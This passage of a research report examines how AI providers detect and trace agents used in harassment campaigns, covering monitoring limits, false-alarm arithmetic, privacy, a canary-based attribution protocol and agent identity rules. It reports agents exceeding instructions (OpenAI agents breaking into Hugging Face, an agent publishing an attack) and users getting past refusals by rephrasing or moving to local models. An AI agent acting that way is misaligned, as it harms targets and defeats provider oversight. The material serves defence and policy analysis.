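Monitoring also has a mathematical limit. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) deals with groups of accounts that jointly copy a company's model by asking it questions. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, an innocent group sends requests that look exactly like the guilty group's. A detector can't tell the two apart, so it must flag them equally often. If the provider tolerates a false alarm in at most a share α of weeks, the detector can catch the guilty group at most α/π of the time. For example, if an innocent lookalike appears in half of all weeks and the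 provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of all weeks, the detector can catch the guilty group at most 2% of the time.

A family's use of agents could resemble a destabilization campaign. Three siblings looking after a confused father might all have agents that write to his doctor, bank and neighbours, sometimes in his name. If their requests looked the same as a campaign's, a better detector reading the same text wouldn't help. The provider would need other evidence, such as a sign that the father had agreed.

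A determined operator can evade any of these methods. However, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that evasion takes effort and may itself look unusual, and that banning accounts has helped against real campaigns.

### Warning signs and lawful activities that look the same

| Warning sign | Lawful activity that looks alike | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
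| The agent writes as a named private person | A carer answers her father's letters for him | Whether he agreed and can see the letters |
| The agent works repeatedly on one individual | A journalist investigates a landlord, or a victim documents abuse | Whether the work produces a record or article, or a stream of messages to people around the individual |
| The agent uses accounts that aren't the operator's | A son pays his mother's bills from her account | Whether she gave permission and still has access herself |
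| The agent continues after somebody asks it to stop | A parent keeps asking for unpaid child support | Whether the messages come openly from one person or from a series of new names |

A victim documenting abuse is the hardest case in the table. She may ask an agent to collect every message from her former partner, arrange them by date, find out where he now lives, and write to the police and her employer about him. A detector that looks for long, hostile work on one former partner would flag her as well as a man like Jane Doe's former boyfriend. If the provider then closed her account, she could lose her evidence.

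Journalism can show some of the same signs. A reporter may write to thirty of a landlord's tenants and continue after his lawyer tells her to stop, but she will normally give her own name, while a destabilization campaign depends on false ones. A combination of signs is much better evidence than any one of them, because few carers pose as a relative's friend and few journalists log in to the landlord's calendar.

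### What providers forbid and what they look for

The written rules already cover most of a destabilization campaign. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to impersonate private individuals without their consent, coordinate harassment across platforms or accounts, or report people in bulk. It also forbids using someone's stored credentials to access their account without their authorisation. That would cover a husband whose household agent uses his wife's saved password without her knowledge.

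Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans tracking people without their consent and compiling dossiers to harass them. It exempts journalism and consensual tracking, unless they are used for a banned purpose. It also makes users responsible for what their agents do. If an agent does something banned and its operator hasn't read its messages, he may escape a criminal conviction for lack of intent, but he has still broken Anthropic's rules.

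OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, similarly ban harassment, impersonation and unauthorised profiling. They also require human review before an automated system takes a high-stakes step that affects someone's employment. An agent that sends a complaint to a woman's employer without that review arguably breaks the rule, even if the complaint is true.

Enforcement is less consistent. Anthropic says in *Threat Intelligence* that it finds misuse through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. In a study of cyber misuse, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and wrote a summary of each. So its investigators do look at whole accounts, at least once something has drawn their attention.

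Anthropic's September 2026 report describes some cases in which safeguards failed to catch misuse. One Chinese security user got help with surveillance across many sessions without any intervention. In Iran, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software. One of the resulting tools identified people from their phone numbers, and another filed mass complaints on Telegram. Anthropic eventually banned 16 accounts. A request to fix code often doesn't show whom the code is for, so refusals probably worked best when the user stated their purpose.

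OpenAI has described in the most detail how it connects separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model writes them, ChatGPT consults them only when a serious concern arises, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. Safe responses improved by 52% in difficult test cases that spanned several conversations and involved danger to other people. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't tell how many cases ChatGPT still gets wrong.

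The summaries cover acute situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, so a man who cancels a woman's dinners would probably not trigger one. But the method could be adapted, because a note such as "third message this month written as this user's former partner" would also be short and factual.

OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra has monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. OpenAI developed these safeguards after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, so they seem to be aimed mainly at agents that exceed their instructions. They might have stopped an agent like MJ Rathbun if publishing an attack counted as unauthorised. They might not stop a campaign that an operator ordered, because the agent would be following its instructions.

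Outsiders can also report misuse. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI promises to review such reports as quickly as possible and tell the sender, "as appropriate", whether it took action. That page dates from May 2026, six months after Doe's complaint.

### Ninety campaigns and ten thousand false alarms

Campaigns are hard to detect automatically mainly because they are rare. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them are running a campaign against somebody. Its detector catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, far better than any of the monitors above.

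The detector finds 90 of the 100 campaigns. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 accounts, or about 10,000 innocent people. If a provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 111 innocent users for every guilty one.

The false-alarm rates in the published tests would be far too high at this scale. If 10 million accounts each held one conversation, the 1.47% rate in the study by Brown and colleagues would produce about 147,000 false alarms, and the 10% rate that Pramod's team allowed would produce a million. Neither team suggests using its monitor to ban people automatically.

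A second check therefore has to remove most of the false flags. Even if it clears none of the 90 abusive accounts, it must clear 9,910 of the 10,000 innocent ones for half of the remaining flags to be correct, and 9,990 for nine out of ten to be correct.

The second check also needs different evidence from the first. The 10,000 innocent users flagged by the first check won't be a random sample. Many will be carers, journalists and people writing bitterly about a divorce, and a second detector that reads the same text is likely to wrongly flag them too.

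A complaint from the target is one such piece of evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one target in five complains to the provider, and that one in 10,000 wrongly flagged users is the subject of a false complaint. The provider would then have 19 accounts with both a flag and a complaint, and 18 of them would be abusive. A reviewer could examine all 19 in a few days. But the provider would miss the other 72 campaigns its detector had flagged. One target in five is also probably too optimistic, because the target of a hidden campaign may not know that anyone is behind it, let alone which company hosts the model.

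The results depend heavily on how common campaigns are. If 10,000 of the 10 million accounts were abusive instead of 100, the same detector would find 9,000 of them with about the same number of false alarms, and nearly half of the accounts it flagged would be abusive. Nobody knows the true figure. Stalking by partners is common, but most stalkers so far have not used an AI agent.

Anthropic's published figures give a rough idea of how bans work in practice. Between January and June 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts for all kinds of violations, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the previous six months, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 of those bans, according to an earlier edition of the figures. Bans rose about eightfold between the two periods, and reversals about twenty-five-fold.

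This suggests that faster enforcement brought more mistakes, though a more generous appeals process could also explain it. Reversals amount to less than 0.4% of bans, but that isn't the error rate, since about 96% of banned users didn't appeal. Some of them were surely spammers who expected to lose the account, and others may have been innocent people who went to another company.

### The privacy of people who never signed up

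A provider can delete a single message after checking it, but to detect a five-week campaign it has to keep five weeks of someone's correspondence, or at least notes on it. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In their tests, with most models, monitors that judged actions still raised alarms in 28% to 48% of the conversations where the agent had immediately refused the harmful request. Those alarms would have cast suspicion on users even though the agent had done nothing harmful.

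Grouping by target goes further, because the targets may never have used the provider's service. To notice that an account keeps acting against one woman, the provider has to keep a record of her and of what others ask their agents to do about her. That record would be very useful to a stalker who worked at the company or to a police force looking for a dissident. The provider would be compiling information about her without her knowledge, which is close to what its own rules forbid users to do.

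There are ways to limit this. Software could group actions within one account and never compare accounts, which would cover an abusive husband but not a team of police operators. It could also store a code instead of the woman's name and delete it after two months. The safety summaries suggest that OpenAI considers short, temporary notes an acceptable compromise where lives are at risk. It is less clear that people would accept such notes to detect something like cancelled dinners, and many would reasonably want to know first how often the system had helped anyone.

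### Several providers, or none

A provider sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that it was increasingly finding bad actors who appeared to use several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) said they may use different models at different stages. Rathbun's operator also switched between providers. If one provider's model writes the complaint to the employer and another provider's model moves the appointment, neither provider has much activity to group together.

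Providers can partly fix this by sharing what they find. Anthropic discovered a network of fake political posts in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about a user who kept coming back. Such a tip is easy to justify when the operation posts propaganda in public. It is harder to justify when the target is a private person, because the companies would have to exchange her name or details about her, and a wrong tip could get an innocent user banned by every provider at once.

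Services that pass requests on to several companies' models are better placed to monitor agents because they can see everything a customer sends through them. Under OpenAI's November rules, services need its approval before giving others direct access to its models. OpenAI could make monitoring a condition of that approval, though no such condition appears in the rules.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no provider to do any of this monitoring, and a ban can achieve little. In Anthropic's Malian case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended his help from Claude, but the finished system kept running because it uses a model on local machines to write its reports on people.

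The Chinese police operators also seem to have turned to local models for work that ChatGPT refused. Stricter monitoring by providers might push more operators to local models. Monitoring would still catch those who don't know how to set one up or don't want to, which may include many jealous former partners. Even Florence, who knew a great deal about computers, used ordinary chatbot websites.

An agent on a private computer still needs other people's services to reach its target. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which lists sustained harassment of a former partner among the misuses of agents, notes that the choice of target determines where an agent interacts with the outside world. A mail service could detect that six new accounts write only to one woman's colleagues, and her calendar service could notify her whenever somebody moves an entry. These checks work whichever model the agent uses.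 The calendar notice doesn't require anyone to read her mail, and it goes to the person who knows whether she wanted the appointment moved. Tracing the agent to its owner would still have to be done separately.

### Blocking, asking and reviewing

Blocking an action is the fastest response and works best for requests that are obviously wrong, such as an order to pose as a named woman's sister. It works badly for a campaign's smaller acts, such as cancelling a dinner, because blocking every request like that would drive customers away. A mistaken block may also stop someone from replying to her father's hospital. Operators can learn from a block that they have been noticed, and they may get around it. One of the Chinese users got what he wanted from Claude by asking again.

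Asking the operator to confirm is cheaper and far less intrusive. Before an agent publishes a post about a named person or writes to somebody's employer, the software would show the operator the text and wait for approval. If Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, this might have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. It might also have stopped the agent of the careless landlord who wanted a bad review removed.

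Asking an operator to confirm a message before an agent sends it would not stop an operator who wants the harm. But it would leave a record that he had seen and approved the message, which a prosecutor would otherwise struggle to prove. These requests have to be rare, because someone who gets fifty a day will approve them all without reading. If they were limited to posts about private people, complaints, and messages in another person's name, most users would rarely see them.

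Human reviewers can judge things that software handles badly, such as whether a daughter really speaks for her father, but they are slow. If we assume fifteen minutes per account, the 10,090 flags in the example would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. It makes more sense to save reviewers for accounts that show several warning signs or that a target has complained about, and to ban an account only after a person has reviewed it.

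Reviewers also see mostly the operator's side. A man's chats may describe his former girlfriend as unstable and dangerous, and nothing in his account will contradict him. A complaint from her, like the one Doe sent to OpenAI, would let the reviewer compare her version with his.

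## Tracing a harmful agent to its owner

Jane Doe could tell OpenAI whose account to look at because she knew the man and his email address. Most targets of an agent would have only its messages, and a provider with millions of accounts can't easily use those messages to find the right account.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Ruben Chocron and colleagues call the problem of tracing a harmful agent to its owner "agent attribution". The target sees the harm and the provider holds the account records, but nothing in an ordinary message connects the harm to an account. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, for instance, is still anonymous.

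Chocron's team argues that the usual ways of tracing someone don't link a harmful agent to its owner. Internet addresses tend to lead to a hosting company instead of a person. A social network can identify the account that posted a message, but that account may be a throwaway. Timing and style may suggest that software wrote the messages without showing whose it was. Police can demand records from a company, but they first need to know which company to ask and roughly which session they want.

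This is a little too pessimistic. The FBI found Florence through a phone number linked to a Google account, and OpenAI itself reported Zhou. A new method would matter most when the operator hasn't made a mistake like Florence's and the provider hasn't noticed anything.

### How the canary protocol works

The protocol involves an agent, its operator, the provider, the target and an authority, which is a body such as a police force that has registered with the provider in advance. Only the authority can ask for a trace, so the target has to report to it first. The trace then goes as follows:

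1. The authority studies the target's report and judges whether the operator is likely to filter what the agent reads.
2. It places a canary, a distinctive signal, in something the agent will read, and notes the time.
3. It asks the provider to search its logs for the canary around that time.
4. If the provider finds the canary, it looks up the account. It can warn the operator or suspend the account itself, or give the account details to the authority where the law allows.

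This works because the agent sends the canary to the model's provider along with the rest of the model's input, and the provider records that input under an account.

If the agent accepts replies, the authority can send it the canary in a message. Otherwise the authority has to put the canary somewhere it expects the agent to visit, along with something that records when the agent reads it. An agent that harasses one person is fairly predictable because it keeps returning to the same inbox or page.

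An exact-text canary is a string that the provider can find with an ordinary search. A reply might mention "the Larkspur-58 booking", which is unlikely to appear in anybody else's conversation. A meaning-based canary is a recurring habit or theme. The person replying might bring every subject back to her vegetable garden, and a trained classifier could detect this even if the wording changed on the way to the model.

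Plenty of people write about their gardens, so one theme isn't enough. The authority therefore picks several canaries at random from a long list, and the provider counts a session as a match only if it finds enough of them. Suppose each of five canaries turns up by chance in 5% of unrelated conversations, independently of the others, and the provider requires at least three. The chance that an unrelated conversation matches is then

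10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about one in 860. Requiring all five would make false matches extremely rare, but the provider would miss the right session whenever its classifier overlooked a single canary.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested agents that talk to people, read web pages or hack. A language model wrote the conversations, which covered 21 harmful scenarios, such as scams and targeted harassment, and 21 innocent ones, such as customer service. They sampled 10,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and built 15 practice websites for the hacking agent.

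When the operator did not interfere and the text reached the model unchanged, the search found nearly all exact-text canaries and produced almost no false matches. Under the same conditions, results for meaning-based canaries were more mixed.

| What the agent was doing | Canaries needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with one person | 7 of 20 | nearly all | about 1% |
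| Posting in a forum | 13 of 20 | about 73% | about 1% |
| Reading web pages | 3 of 5 | nearly all | almost none |
| Hacking practice websites | 5 of 7 | all | 3.8% |

Results were worse for forum threads because the threads are long, so more of the canaries appear in them by chance. The hacking figures may slightly overstate performance, since the researchers chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed.

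At a false-match rate of 1%, a search window with 200,000 active sessions would produce about 2,000 innocent matches. The researchers want the provider to rank the matches and have a person review the best few, not punish accounts automatically. If the agent is still writing, the authority could also repeat the trace with new canaries and keep only the accounts that match every time. If the errors were independent, a second round would leave about 20 innocent accounts and a third would probably leave none. They wouldn't be fully independent, because some people's conversations are so varied that they are more likely to match any set of canaries.

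An operator can make tracing harder by interfering with what the agent reads, and exact-text canaries are more vulnerable to this than meaning-based ones. But interference can also remove information the agent needs. In the hacking tests, an agent whose operator tried to strip out the canaries solved far fewer challenges. Chocron's team concludes that the authority has the advantage, provided it ties the canaries to something useful to the agent. That is less certain for a campaign against a person, because an agent posing as a friend might need only a rough idea of what the target said, whereas a hacking agent fails if it loses a file name.

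How long it takes to search logs depends mainly on how many sessions were active around the time the authority noted, not on the size of the provider's whole archive. The provider can also divide the search among many machines. The researchers tried exact-text searches on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, and searching the numerical codes that models use for pieces of text was about twice as fast as searching the letters. These results suggest that the searches are manageable, though 13,000 sessions is tiny compared with a large provider's traffic. Meaning-based searches would need more preparation, because the provider would have to keep the classifier's input ready for every customer in case of a trace request.

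The conversations are the weakest part of the evidence. The same small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote them and inserted the canaries, and the classifier used that model's internal signals. Real people may express a theme in ways this classifier would miss.

### A target who is still receiving messages

Suppose the woman with the wrong calendar keeps getting texts from somebody posing as her friend. She reports them, and an officer helps her write an ordinary reply that mentions a made-up booking reference. The agent passes the reply to its model. The model's provider finds the reference in its logs and, in the same session, an instruction to write as the friend. That instruction would be much better evidence than the reference, which shows only that the agent read her reply.

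A simple reference might well be enough to trace the agent to its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* gives a bitter former partner as an example of an operator who means harm but probably wouldn't filter out canaries. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since many abusers in the New York study used passwords they already knew.

The victim shouldn't try this alone, since answering an impostor can bring more messages. The authority should also tell the provider if the suspect may be her partner, because the protocol lets the provider respond by warning the operator. That is sensible when an agent has malfunctioned, but a violent partner would learn from the warning that she had reported him.

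She would have no one to reply to for much of the campaign. A moved appointment has no sender, and the false complaint went to her manager, who would have to agree to reply to the supposed customer. If the agent reads her calendar, the authority could put a canary in a new entry, though the researchers say they haven't fully tested canaries placed in advance for an agent to find.

A trace would fail if the operator ran the agent on their own computer with an open-weight model, because no provider would have a log to search. An agent using an open-weight model hosted by a company would still be traceable, and many people rent hosted models to avoid running their own.

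If nobody knows which provider the agent uses, the authority has to ask every participating provider, and the right one may not be among them. The logs may also lead only to a company that resells access to the model, which would then have to search its own records. If the operator uses several models, one provider may have the record of the reply while others have the records of the rest of the campaign.

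Once a campaign has ended, there is no agent to write to. But the protocol allows any long enough text the agent has already read to serve as a canary, so an unusual sentence from one of the target's old replies might work. The harassing messages themselves might also be in the logs, if the agent sent them exactly as the model wrote them. Both searches depend on the provider still having the logs. If it deletes them after 30 days and the target takes six weeks to find somebody who believes her, the agent can be traced only if it writes again.

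A successful trace identifies an account, but the account holder may not be the culprit. An outsider may have hijacked an innocent person's agent. A husband who is harassing his wife could also have opened the account in her name, which would make her appear to be harassing herself.

### Using a trace to unmask a critic

A canary works just as well on an agent that has harmed nobody. If a dissident has an agent run an anonymous account that criticises a government, an official could reply with a canary, complain of harassment and ask for a trace. A stalker could try the same with a woman who has moved away and lets an agent answer her email, hoping the account details include her new address. A canary on a public web page could expose even more people, because the provider's logs would show every account whose agent had read the page.

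Chocron and colleagues recognise the risk of surveillance and retaliation. They would limit requests to bodies with a proper reason to make them, under a clear policy and legal process. The provider would record every request and review it before disclosing a name or acting against an account.

These rules should stop a stalker who applies directly. They would be less effective against one who persuaded a police officer to apply for him. A man with dozens of official-looking reports on his former girlfriend might manage that. Checking that requests are authentic would also help, since the Chinese police operators claimed to have forged US court documents.

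When a state is behind the harassment, the outcome depends on whom the provider agrees to register, since a police force that harasses dissidents is still a law-enforcement agency. The paper also allows a commercial entity to act as an authority, which seems unwise. eBay's security team, which included former police officers, would have looked like a respectable applicant.

A record of requests protects people only if someone independent reads it. The protocol also assumes that the provider won't tell the operator about an investigation. This secrecy makes sense when the operator is a real harasser, but it also prevents an innocent critic from objecting before the provider reveals their name.

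The provider's own review is the best of these safeguards, as long as the reviewer checks for the alleged harm as well as the canary. If the authority complains of forged messages, the reviewer should be able to find them in the account's logs. The dissident's logs would instead contain criticism of a government, and the woman's would contain answers to her email. A provider could also require a court order before releasing any name, but still suspend abusive accounts without one. A suspension would not give a stalker an address, though it might satisfy a government that wants to silence a critic.

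### Agents that carry identification

The main alternative is to have agents carry identification from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a principle of "traceable identity", under which each agent would have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that expire and that it can't pass on. People dealing with the agent could check what it was, and investigators could later link its actions to it.

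Existing designs differ in how much they reveal about an agent's owner. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, describes how an agent using Google's A2A protocol publishes an "Agent Card" with its name, skills and web address. The survey doesn't list the owner among the card's contents, but it also covers credentials that tie an agent to a person or organisation. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) goes further, proposing a record of every action an agent takes, with identifiers for the agent and its owner, in a form that would reveal later tampering. The proposal comes from an author at one company and is not an agreed standard.

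An identifier might make it possible to trace a saved message to its sender even after a campaign has ended, without anyone having to plant anything or wait for another message. It could also work for an agent on a private computer. But a harasser has no reason to attach one. Identifiers would stop him only if mail services and social networks blocked agents without them, and those services may not be able to tell an agent using an ordinary account from a person.

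American bills only partly address the problem of tracing a harmful agent to its owner. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it is pending in committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Companies that offer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use special interfaces on large platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the result as a list of providers that people can use to establish human ownership of agents. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), also covers individuals who run an agent for themselves and would let platforms block agents that repeatedly facilitate malicious activity.

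However, the bill is mainly meant to protect the agent's user. The draft requires the agent to keep a record of its actions, but the record is for the user, who can have it deleted. In a destabilization campaign, that user is the operator. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a browser and act "as" the user, which is how an agent with a stolen password would probably work.

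Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office, says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidance on how organisations can verify who built and operates each agent on their systems. This might help an employer trace a harassing agent on its own network, but it wouldn't help a woman who gets texts from a stranger's agent. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, described in MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), would make AI-powered web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit. That could reveal who was collecting information about a target, but not who was sending her messages.

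China's first policy framework for agents, from May 2026, discusses registration platforms and digital identities for them, according to Geopolitechs. A Chinese registry could help the police find a harasser, but it could also help them identify the critic behind an agent without planting a canary or asking a foreign company for information.

Identifiers reduce privacy more than canaries do. Tracing an agent with a canary exposes one operator after a complaint, or a few if the search goes wrong, while putting an owner's name on every action exposes every owner all the time. A code that only its issuer could link to a person, and only under a court order, would be a sensible compromise. But *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) lists both privacy-preserving identification and linking an agent to whoever it acts for as problems that need research.

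### What providers have adopted

No AI provider is publicly known to use the canary protocol. Its inventors tested it on made-up conversations, public web pages and their own practice websites, and they report no trial on a provider's live logs.

Identifiers are further along, mostly in business software. Google has published the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, and HashiCorp's Vault, which stores companies' passwords and keys, now accepts a standard type of software identity that agents can hold. According to Srinivasan (2026), NIST made agent identity a research priority in an initiative announced in February 2026. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. The tools already in use let companies check the agents that connect to their systems, but someone who receives a forged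 text message cannot use them.
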